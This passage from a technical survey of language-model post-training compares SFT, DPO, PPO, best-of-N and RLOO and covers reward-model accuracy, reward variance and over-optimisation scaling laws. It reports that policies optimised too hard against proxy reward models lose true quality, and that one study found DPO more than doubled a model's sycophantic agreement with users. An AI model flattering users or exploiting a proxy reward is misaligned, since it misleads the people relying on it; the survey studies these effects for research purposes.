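| URIAL prompt | 4.9% | 41% | 1.29 |
| SFT on LIMA's examples | 5.8% | 42% | 4.63 |
| New last layer only | 14.0% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 23.0% | 68% | 1.00 |

Across the 7B and 13B models, the last layer recovered 100% of the improvement in safety, 78% in truthfulness and 58% in arithmetic. In one example, the modified model worked through a bakery bill step by step, as the chat model did, but added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894 instead of $694. Fine-tuning on *LIMA*'s examples, which include 13 refusals, made the model more harmful than the base model.

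Llama 2 Chat was trained with both SFT and RLHF, so these figures reflect their combined effect. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning ability may be less superficial than the style of chat models.

### How little information is enough?

Part of the disagreement comes from the vagueness of the hypothesis. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, gave it a precise form. They define the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score with that model's help:

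$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ is the target score, $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $P_\theta$ is a program $P$ that can use those weights. The program might contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a set of added weights, all of which count towards its length in bits. The hypothesis is that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one with a pretrained model.

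By this measure, it holds up well. None of the three base models tested, SmolLM3 3B and two sizes of Olmo 3, scored above 30% on GSM8K without help. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. One of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs added little.

Post-training made good performance far easier to reach. The Olmo 3 7B base model needed a program of about five million bits to achieve its best GSM8K score, while programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly helped the post-trained model. Post-training also raised the best score that SmolLM3 could reach, from 58.4% to 82.8%. This rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that post-training only selects a style, but Vergara-Browne and colleagues note that both models' post-training data included training examples for these benchmarks.

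Their definition also leaves out the effort of finding the program. A prompt of a few hundred bytes counts as short even if someone tried thousands of others first. So very little information can be enough to make a base model do a task well, even if training takes a great deal of data to find that information. On this reading, the results with short programs are compatible with the steady gains from more arithmetic examples.

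### Copying a stronger model's answers or learning from its preferences

A developer with access to a stronger model can use it as a teacher, which writes answers for SFT, or as a critic, which chooses between answers for preference training. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) compared the two uses by training base models from the Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek families. Both uses drew on the same prompts, about 46,000 opening messages from ShareGPT, a site where people share their ChatGPT conversations.

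In the SFT-only runs, a model learned from the answers of a teacher (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Claude) to all the prompts. In the two-stage runs, it learned from a teacher's answers to 10% of the prompts and then was trained with DPO on the rest. Each preference pair contained one answer from the teacher and one from the model after SFT, and GPT-4 or Claude picked the better one. The split was set at 10% because Llama 7B had gained little from SFT on more prompts than that.

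The judge was the same model as the critic and used the same instructions. It compared each trained model with text-davinci-003 on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, without AlpacaEval 2's length correction.

With GPT-3.5 as the teacher and GPT-4 or Claude as the critic, SFT on the critic's own answers matched or beat the two-stage pipeline of SFT on GPT-3.5's answers followed by DPO on every base model. The pipeline could beat SFT on GPT-3.5's answers alone by more than ten percentage points, though GPT-4's feedback gave Llama 7B a much smaller gain. When GPT-4 was both teacher and critic, adding DPO gave little or no improvement over SFT on all of GPT-4's answers. The same was true when Claude filled both roles for Llama 7B.

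Sharma and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent benefit of AI feedback came from DPO making up for poor demonstrations. Popular SFT datasets contained answers from GPT-3.5, while the preference labels came from the stronger GPT-4.

#### Swapping the preference data

Llama 7B was trained on the pairs built for Mistral 7B, and Mistral 7B on those built for Llama 7B, to find out why Llama 7B had gained so little. The table shows win rates, each with a standard error of about 1.7 points.

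| Model trained | Pairs with Llama 7B's answers | Pairs with Mistral 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Switching the preference pairs changed either model's score by 2.6 points, which could be chance, while switching the base model changed it by 23.5 points. Poor preference data therefore does not explain Llama's low score, and Sharma and colleagues suspect that the base model limits what DPO can achieve.

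The swap was only partial because the other answer in every pair still came from the teacher. The table also shows final win rates instead of gains, so some of Mistral's lead must have existed before DPO. The result is only weak evidence that the source of preference data never matters, but Lambert and colleagues found that including the policy's own answers helped.

#### A bandit with 100 actions

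Sharma and colleagues use a bandit problem, a simple task in which a learner chooses one action from a fixed set and receives a reward, to show how imitation can be the better method. Their version has 100 actions, ordered from worst to best. A strong teacher mostly chooses actions around the 80th percentile, and a weak student chooses actions around the 40th.

For SFT, the student imitates 500,000 of the teacher's choices and so ends up near the 80th percentile. For preference training, the student draws 500,000 pairs of its own actions, and the true reward decides which action in each pair is better. A reward model $r$ learns from these labels, and the new policy is

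$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_s(a)\,\exp\big(r(a)/\beta\big)$$

where $\pi_s(a)$ is the probability that the student originally gave to action $a$, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The formula multiplies the student's old probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward. Suppose an excellent action has a learned reward 0.3 higher than an ordinary one. Its relative odds rise by a factor of $e^3$, or about 20. If the student was originally 10,000 times less likely to choose it, it is still 500 times less likely.

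Preference training improves the student but leaves it well below the teacher, even though every label is correct. The student almost never tries the best actions, so the labels contain almost no information about them. Lowering $\beta$ would push the policy further, but towards actions for which the reward model's scores are mostly guesswork. If the student sometimes chose actions above the 80th percentile, preference training could make those actions more common, and the student could overtake the teacher.

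In the language experiments, unlike the bandit experiment, one answer in each pair came from the teacher. So a lack of good answers in the data can't fully explain why DPO added so little when GPT-4 was the teacher.

#### Why human data may be different

Preference training improved InstructGPT, even though its contractors both wrote the demonstrations and ranked the answers. Sharma and colleagues suggest that contractors who must write thousands of detailed, well-informed answers may lack the knowledge or incentive to write them well, but can still recognise a better answer when they see one. Their preferences can therefore train a model to give better answers than their demonstrations would.

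Demonstrations can be cheaper than comparisons when an AI model produces both. GPT-4 can write good answers without tiring, and comparing two answers may take more computing than writing one because the model has to read both. For GPT-4o, however, *Balancing the Budget* put the cost of a demonstration above that of a comparison.

SFT on GPT-4's answers still depends indirectly on RLHF. OpenAI trained GPT-4 with RLHF, and a model that copies its answers picks up some of the effects of that training, as text-davinci-002 may have done from earlier OpenAI models. A laboratory building the strongest model can't use this method, because it has no better model to copy.

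Using GPT-4 as the judge makes the comparison less certain. GPT-4 tends to favour answers like its own, which helps a model that copied them, but the two-stage models had trained directly on GPT-4's preferences. Without human judges, we can't tell which advantage was larger. AlpacaEval also mostly tests open-ended answers, where style matters a lot, so models with equal win rates may differ in accuracy.

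### Results with newer teachers

The Allen Institute's *Olmo 3* (2025) offers a more recent but less controlled comparison. Its reasoning model had already gone through extensive SFT, and further SFT on reasoning written by Qwen3 32B, a strong open model, made performance worse. Performance improved when DPO was used instead to train the model to prefer the same Qwen3 answers over much poorer ones. Qwen3's answers could therefore still be useful after the model had stopped improving by imitating them.

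This does not directly contradict Sharma and colleagues, who trained on far fewer examples and measured chat performance. They also paired the teacher's answers with the model's own, whereas the Olmo team took most of the rejected answers from weak models to make the gap in quality as wide as possible. The idea behind the Olmo approach, called delta learning, is that the difference in quality between two answers matters more than how good either one is.

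The method does not work on every model without adjustment. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes DPO on a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token. The training pairs were of the same kind, with good answers from Qwen3 32B and poor ones from Qwen3 0.6B. At first, DPO made the model less accurate than SFT alone, although the same recipe had caused no such loss in an ordinary model. After the developers turned off the mechanisms that spread work evenly among the parts, DPO improved helpfulness and preserved reasoning.

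Training on preference pairs with a wide gap can also teach unwanted habits. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the rate at which Olmo 3 7B agreed with users to please them more than doubled after DPO and stayed high after RLVR. Training only on the Qwen3 pairs produced more of this behaviour than training only on pairs that a GPT model had judged. A large and a small Qwen3 model differ in more than the quality of their reasoning, and DPO may reinforce any of those differences.

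## How much depends on the preference data and the reward model?

Changing the preference data has affected the final policy more than changing the algorithm, the reward model or the training prompts. A bad reward model can ruin a policy, but among reasonably good reward models, the most accurate one often doesn't train the best policy.

### Changing one part at a time

In the most direct comparison, *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) started every run from the same SFT model, Tülu 2 13B, which is based on Llama 2. They varied the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts used in PPO, and tested the resulting models on 11 benchmarks.

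To compare preference datasets, they ran DPO on each of 14. The table shows the results for five of them. The average covers the three areas shown plus factual knowledge, reasoning and programming.

| Preference data | Pairs | Instruction following | Truthfulness | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 44.2 | 56.6 | 91.8 | 56.8 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 (users' votes) | about 20,000 | 50.8 | 58.5 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
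| SHP-2 (votes on web forums) | 500,000 | 45.6 | 62.2 | 90.4 | 56.9 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's crowdworkers) | about 159,000 | 45.4 | 65.6 | 93.1 | 58.1 |
| UltraFeedback, one overall rating | about 61,000 | 51.1 | 67.6 | 92.1 | 60.3 |
| UltraFeedback, average of several ratings | about 61,000 | 52.8 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 61.0 |

The number of preference pairs in a dataset was a poor predictor of how much it improved the model. SHP-2 has eight times as many pairs as UltraFeedback but raised the average score by only 0.1 points. Training on Chatbot Arena votes improved instruction following but made safety much worse, perhaps because users tend to vote for the chatbot that does what they ask. None of these datasets changed factual knowledge much.

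The last two rows draw on the same pool of AI-written answers. In one, GPT-4 gave each answer a single overall rating. In the other, it rated qualities such as honesty and helpfulness separately, and the answer with the higher average counted as better. That change in labelling alone added 0.7 points. Ivison and colleagues conclude that correctly identifying the better answer in each pair matters more than the quality of the answers. Lambert and colleagues later suspected that weak answers in UltraFeedback had held back their 70B model, so the conclusion may not hold once the policy is much stronger than the models that wrote the data.

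Ivison and colleagues also trained a reward model and ran PPO on five of the datasets. PPO beat DPO by 0.7 points on average. It led by 2.9 points in programming, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but trailed by 2.5 in truthfulness. With UltraFeedback, PPO led by 1.2 points, the figure Lambert gave in his newsletter.

Next they replaced the 13B reward model with a 70B one. The larger model scored more than ten points higher on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. It was also better at picking the best of 16 answers from the SFT model. Yet PPO against the larger reward model raised the policy's average score by less than a point. Only arithmetic improved much, by five points on GSM8K.

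New prompts for PPO helped least. Prompts chosen to match a mathematics test improved mathematics performance, but a broader mix raised the average score little or not at all.

Ivison and colleagues therefore rank preference data first, then the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts. Data leads partly because they compared 14 datasets of very uneven quality but only two algorithms, which left more room for a good or bad choice of data. But in a fairer comparison, moving from HH-RLHF, a respectable dataset, to the best version of UltraFeedback still gained 2.9 points, more than twice what PPO added.

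The weak effect of the larger reward model has several likely causes. RewardBench consists of fixed answers, mostly from other models, whereas PPO needs a reward model that can tell better answers from worse ones among those written by the policy being trained. PPO also achieves only part of the improvement that a reward model makes possible, as Hou and colleagues' best-of-N results showed. And PPO can reinforce only answers that the policy already writes, which may explain why GSM8K was an exception, since the SFT model solved about half of its problems before PPO.

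### Over-optimisation

A policy can also get worse by training too hard against its reward model. Measuring this with human judges would take a very large number of labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, with best-of-N or PPO, and tracked the gold score.

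One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge". Out of 100, it was a description of a tornado. The tornado answer had a higher proxy score than "A sponge" (0.90 compared with 0.23) but a lower gold score (−0.34 compared with 0.48).

Averaged over many prompts, the gold score followed a smooth curve. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. Then

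$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $R$ is the gain in gold score, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method. (This $\beta$ is not the KL coefficient.) Roughly, $\alpha$ is how fast the answers improve at first and $\beta$ is how strongly over-optimisation pulls them back. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it went on to predict results with up to 60,000.

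The best-of-N curve is a parabola. It peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. To find the peak for reinforcement learning, set the slope to zero:

$$\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

Suppose, for illustration, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$. The gain peaks at $d = e^{1.5} = 4.48$, a KL divergence of about 20, where it equals $\beta d = 1.79$. It falls to zero at $d = 12.18$. The last column shows the same curve with a slightly smaller $\beta$.

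| $d$ | KL divergence | Gain with $\beta = 0.40$ | Gain with $\beta = 0.35$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 4 | 1.45 | 1.51 |
| 4.48 | 20 | **1.79** | 2.13 |
| 6.41 | 41 | 1.65 | **2.24** |
| 9.00 | 81 | 1.09 | 2.08 |
| 12.18 | 148 | 0.00 | 1.52 |

Lowering $\beta$ by an eighth raises the peak by a quarter and doubles the KL divergence at which it occurs. In the PPO experiments, $\beta$ fell steadily as the reward model grew, while $\alpha$ stayed nearly constant. So a larger reward model hardly speeds up the early gains, but it lets training continue for longer before the answers get worse.

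More preference data also raised the gold score, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Collecting new comparisons helped more than repeating the same ones. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons left the loss at 0.684, against 0.693 for random guessing, while one pass over 8,000 comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

Policy size mattered less. A 6B policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2B one and gained less, but both scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

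Gao and colleagues distinguish two ways a proxy can mislead. If its scores are the truth plus well-behaved random noise, optimisation wastes some effort on the noise, but the true score still rises. The true score falls only if the proxy also rewards a pattern from its training data where that pattern no longer holds. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may reward length without limit, and the policy may then write answers far longer than any in the data. They attribute most of $\beta$ to this second kind of failure.

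The KL penalty did not prevent the problem in these experiments. At any given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding that human ratings of InstructGPT were poor without a KL penalty, because a run of fixed length with no penalty may continue past the point where quality peaks. Gao and colleagues caution that the result could depend on their settings.

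Collecting new comparisons during training should help more. If the developers split training into $k$ equal rounds and retrain the reward model on fresh answers between them, the formula predicts an extra gain of $\beta d \log k$. In the example above, two rounds would add 1.24 at $d = 4.48$. The prediction assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round, which Gao and colleagues did not test. Their design also leaves out one source of error, because human labellers, unlike the gold model, can prefer an answer that only looks right.

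Later work has extended these curves. DPO trains no separate reward model, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO and similar methods over-optimise too. It measured quality by GPT-4 win rate, and the reinforcement learning curve fitted those win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) added the amount of preference data to the formula. With a 70B gold model and proxies of 0.6B to 4B, the new formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results.

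Over-optimisation also affects generative reward models, which are language models that write out a verdict instead of outputting a number. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained a 4B policy against a 4B judge that reasoned before answering. When the judge had been trained for the task, the policy's gold rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501, below the 542 that a policy trained against the untrained judge had at the same step. With judges that gave a verdict without reasoning, the policy trained against the trained judge stayed ahead throughout and peaked at 961, compared with 476 for the untrained judge. Training the judge therefore raised the peak in both cases, but with the reasoning judge, a developer who stopped late would have lost the benefit.

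### Why accuracy is not enough

A reward model's accuracy is the share of answer pairs it puts in the right order. It doesn't measure how far apart the scores are, and reinforcement learning depends on those gaps. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that training is slow whenever the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the answers the policy is likely to write. They measure the spread by the reward variance, which is the average squared distance of those scores from their mean.

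In an invented example, a policy writes four answers to a prompt equally often and two others almost never. Two reward models each rank all six answers perfectly.

| Answer | How often the policy writes it | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brilliant | almost never | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Good | 25% | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| Fair | 25% | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Poor | 25% | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Bad | 25% | 0.48 | 0.10 |
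| Gibberish | almost never | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The policy's average score is about 0.5 under either model. The good answer scores 0.40 above that average under model B but only 0.02 above it under model A, so each update with A pushes the policy towards that answer one-twentieth as strongly. The reward variance is 0.085 for B and 0.00025 for A. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power of −1/3. Other things being equal, that minimum is about seven times as long for A. Multiplying all of A's scores by a constant greater than 1 would speed up training, but it would also widen the gap between the brilliant answer and the gibberish. Razin and colleagues therefore put all reward models on a common scale before comparing them.

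Which reward model is better can depend on the policy being trained. A much weaker policy might write gibberish half the time and bad answers the other half. Model A separates those two by 0.48 and B by only 0.10, so A would now train the policy faster. Razin and colleagues also proved more generally that for some pairs of reward models, each is far better than the other for a different set of starting policies.

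The theory makes simplifying assumptions, such as exact gradients, so they also ran experiments. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with RLOO, a simpler alternative to PPO that compares several answers to the same prompt, as GRPO does. They used an existing reward model as the true reward. They trained five other reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from UltraFeedback, and made a sixth by moving the true scores closer together without changing their order. The table shows four of these six and the true reward.

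| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half and half | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed true scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| The true reward itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed model was perfectly accurate but improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the imperfect reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. The negative correlation is largely due to the squeezed model, which Razin and colleagues built to be accurate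 and slow, and they say that accuracy is not always a disadvantage. The average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

High reward variance also doesn't help if the reward model is inaccurate. In a second experiment with public reward models, the model whose scores varied most produced the largest rise in its own score, but not the largest rise in the true reward. Accuracy becomes more important as training continues, because a policy trained against an inaccurate reward model stops improving sooner and may get worse. Best-of-N depends only on how the reward model ranks responses, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for that method.

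Razin and colleagues' results suggest a practical reason to collect preferences on the policy's own answers. A reward model trained on such preferences had twice the reward variance of one trained only on UltraFeedback. The results also support the explanation above for the 70B reward model's weak effect, which is that a reward model can score well on RewardBench and still give similar rewards to the answers of the policy being trained.

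### Benchmark scores and training results

Direct tests of reward model benchmarks show the same split between best-of-N and reinforcement learning. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a harder benchmark of 1,865 prompts on subjects such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, a reward model must score the one correct answer above three wrong ones. They used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers from Tülu 3 8B SFT. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers.

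They then ran PPO with 17 of the reward models, starting from the same SFT model, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before PPO. The best-of-16 column covers a different set of tasks, so scores can be compared only within a column.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tülu 3 8B, trained on data that included Tülu 3's pairs | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
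| Three built on Tülu 3 8B, deliberately poor | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two built on Tülu 3 8B, trained only on Skywork's pairs | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

Training with the worst reward model lowered the policy's score by 16 points. Above a RewardBench 2 score of about 50, however, more accurate reward models did not produce better policies. The nine reward models in the top row differed by 19 points on the benchmark, but the policies they trained differed by only 1.2. The best of these policies was trained with a reward model that scored 55.6, the second lowest of the nine. That policy slightly outperformed the Allen Institute's DPO policy, which scored 60.3.

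The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were the best of the 17 on the benchmark and in best-of-16 sampling, but PPO training with them barely improved the policy. Weakening the KL penalty did not close the gap. Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model should come from the same line of models as the policy. They advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading the model itself.

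It is less clear why this mismatch matters so much. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tülu 3 8B share the same pretraining and differ only in post-training, so different pretraining data can't explain the failure. Poor ranking of the starting policy's answers can't explain it either, because best-of-16 used those same answers. That leaves at least two possibilities. The Llama-based models may have given the policy's answers scores that were in the right order but too close together, as in the example of model A. Or they may have scored the first answers well but scored the answers badly once PPO had changed the policy. Malik and colleagues did not measure reward variance during PPO, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right.

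The two reward models trained only on Skywork's pairs had the right base model, but their training prompts were unlike those used in PPO, and they also did worse. PPO therefore seems to need a reward model suited to both the policy's style and its prompts.

Other tests also show that a reward model's accuracy on fixed answers can be a misleading guide to results after RLHF. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* that, among the best reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to give worse results after RLHF. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, the most accurate version of a judge did not always train the best policy.

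### What a reward model inherits from its base

A reward model keeps some of the strengths and habits of the language model it is built on. When Malik and colleagues trained reward models on the same combined dataset, the one built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 71.6 on mathematics, compared with 61.7 for the one built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 69.9 for one built on a 70B Llama. Overall scores ranged from 68.2 to 73.3 across 7B and 8B base models that already had post-training, and from 63.5 to 68.2 across datasets on a fixed Tülu 3 8B SFT base. By this measure, the base model and the preference data mattered about equally. The reward models also tended to score answers from their own base model, or closely related models, slightly higher than other reward models did.

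Reward models also inherit values from the pretrained models they are built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, had reward models score every token in their vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Two reward models from the same developer were trained on the same preference data, but the one built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, and the one built on Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest. Across ten leading reward models and 54 prompts, those based on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, and those based on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. The same difference appeared in the word probabilities of the original pretrained models.

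To test whether preference training removes the difference, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed until about a third of the way through training, then stopped shrinking. It took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to bring the two models close together. A reward model built on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. In another developer's reward models, a large gap remained after more than 630,000 pairs, but their training included a term meant to preserve the base model's abilities, which may have preserved its biases as well.

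Many preference datasets, including UltraFeedback as Ivison and colleagues used it, have fewer than 100,000 pairs, so two developers could use the same labels and still reward somewhat different values. But one-word answers are far from normal use, and Christian and colleagues did not train policies to test whether the bias carries over.

Reward models built on different base models can score full answers similarly when they are trained on the same preference data. *PoEM* (2026) tried to reproduce the scores of an 8B reward model from the Chinese developer Skywork by combining the scores of other reward models. Five smaller models trained on the same preference data, but built on various Qwen and Llama models, explained 87% of the variation in its scores among answers to the same prompt. Nine reward models from other groups explained only 55%. The comparison isn't clean, because those of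 the nine that had been tested on RewardBench 2 also scored lower there. Still, it suggests that the preference data largely determine how a reward model ranks ordinary answers, while the base model has more influence on questions the data rarely cover, such as whether love is greater than freedom.

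## Can simpler methods replace PPO?

Simpler methods can probably replace PPO for open-ended conversation, as long as the model learns from its own answers or chooses among them. Reinforcement learning without PPO's value model has done at least as well as PPO, and picking the best of 16 answers achieved more than half of PPO's gain, as judged by humans. DPO on a fixed set of preference pairs takes little compute but is less reliable. It comes close to PPO in conversation, but it did worse on summaries than DPO trained on fresh answers, and it failed completely on one programming test.

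| Method | What it removes from the PPO stage | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | All training of the policy | A reward model, and N answers to every user request |
| Rejection sampling | The value model and the policy gradient | A reward model and sampled answers |
| REINFORCE, RLOO, GRPO | The value model | A reward model, a reference model and sampled answers |
| DPO | The value model, the reward model and sampling | A reference model and preference pairs |

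### Best-of-N: no training

Best-of-N leaves the policy's weights alone, but it still changes which answers users see. To measure the change, rank every answer the policy might give to a prompt by its reward, and let $u$ be the share of the policy's answers that score lower than a given one. A single sample is equally likely to have any $u$ between 0 and 1. The best of $N$ samples has density $Nu^{N-1}$, because any of the $N$ could win and the other $N-1$ must score lower. The KL divergence from the original policy is therefore

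$$D_{\text{KL}} = \int_0^1 N u^{N-1}\log\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\,du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

Ties between answers make the true value smaller, so the formula is an upper bound. It gives $2.773 - 0.938 = 1.835$ for $N = 16$ and 5.93 for $N = 1{,}024$. For large $N$, each doubling adds only about 0.69, so a divergence of 20 would take more than a billion answers per prompt. Best-of-N cannot move as far from the starting policy as PPO can, which limits both the possible gain and the possible damage.

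In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) compared best-of-N with PPO, which the InstructGPT experiment did not do. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 10,000 AI-written demonstrations. Crowdworkers then compared pairs of the fine-tuned model's answers to another 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained the reward model on these comparisons. Crowdworkers also compared each finished model's answers with text-davinci-003's on 805 instructions.

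| LLaMA 7B | Human win rate |
|---|---|
| No post-training | 6.5% |
| SFT | 44.3% |
| SFT, then more SFT on the preferred answers | 37.9% |
| SFT, then rejection sampling | 45.7% |
| SFT with best-of-1,024 | 50.7% |
| SFT, then PPO | 55.1% |

Most of these figures have a standard error of about 1.7 points. Best-of-16 scored 51%, so using 64 times as many samples did not improve the score. Dubois and colleagues also saw over-optimisation with human feedback.

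The table also shows how much each stage contributed. In log-odds, SFT added 2.44 units and PPO added 0.43. PPO contributed less here than in InstructGPT, which led its SFT model by about one unit, but here it had far fewer comparisons to learn from. Style also accounts for some of the gain. Best-of-16 raised the average answer length from 278 to 570 characters, PPO's answers were longer still, and the crowdworkers tended to prefer long answers.

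### Rejection sampling: no policy gradient

Best-of-N needs a lot of compute in use because the model must generate many answers to every request. Rejection sampling moves that work into training, by teaching the policy to write the winning answer at the first attempt. In AlpacaFarm, the model trained on best-of-N winners scored only 1.4 points above SFT, while best-of-1,024 scored 6.4 above. Training on the answers that crowdworkers had preferred did worse than stopping after SFT. OpenAI's FeedME also trained on human-approved answers, but it kept only those with the top rating. This is a stricter filter, because the better of two answers may still be poor.

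One weakness of rejection sampling is that the rejected answers aren't used to train the policy. A policy gradient uses every answer, raising the probability of those that score above the expected reward and lowering the probability of those that score below it. Suppose a policy generates four answers to a prompt, with the rewards shown below. The other columns show how strongly each method pushes the policy towards each answer, with negative numbers meaning away from it.

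| Reward | Rejection sampling | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1 | +1.33 | +1.63 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.67 | −0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.67 | −0.82 |

### REINFORCE and GRPO: no value model

To tell a good answer from an ordinary one, REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, can replace PPO's value model with something much simpler, such as the average reward so far. RLOO, short for "REINFORCE leave-one-out", samples $k$ answers to each prompt and compares each one with the average of the others:

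$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left[R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j\right]\nabla\log\pi(y_i\mid x)$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward of answer $y_i$ minus its KL penalty, and $\nabla\log\pi(y_i\mid x)$ is the direction of weight change that makes that answer more likely. GRPO subtracts the average reward of the whole group and usually divides by the group's standard deviation. In the example, the first answer's advantage is $2.0 - 0.67 = 1.33$ under RLOO and $(2.0 - 1.0)/0.61 = 1.63$ under GRPO.

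Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Back to Basics* that language models don't need PPO's protection against unstable updates. Researchers designed PPO for policies that start out random, where one unlucky batch can ruin training. After SFT, a language model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens, so its updates are much steadier. In their runs, PPO's clipping affected the loss less than 5% of the time, and removing it did no harm. The reward also arrives only when an answer is complete, so they saw little reason to estimate the value of each partial answer.

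The experiments used Reddit summaries and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness conversations. GPT-4 compared each model's output with the reference summary or the answer that Anthropic's crowdworkers had preferred.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Conversation, Pythia 6.9B | Conversation, LLaMA 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 samples | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| Rejection sampling, 4 samples | 73.2% | 42.1% | 63.3% |
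| RLOO, 2 samples | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| Rejection sampling, 2 samples | 72.1% | 37.7% | 58.4% |
| REINFORCE, average reward as baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

PPO's 32.0% is hard to trust because its answers on LLaMA conversations averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with about 61 for RLOO with four samples and 104 for DPO. The PPO run probably went wrong, and a better-tuned one might have closed much of the gap. The results on summaries are more credible, and there REINFORCE led PPO by only three points. Those results support dropping the value model, but they don't show that doing so improves on well-tuned PPO.

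Rejection sampling did better here than in AlpacaFarm and came within two points of RLOO on conversation when both used four samples. But when Ahmadian and colleagues added heavy random noise to the rewards, rejection sampling lost far more reward than RLOO, because noise can easily change which answer ranks first.

### DPO: no reward model and no sampling

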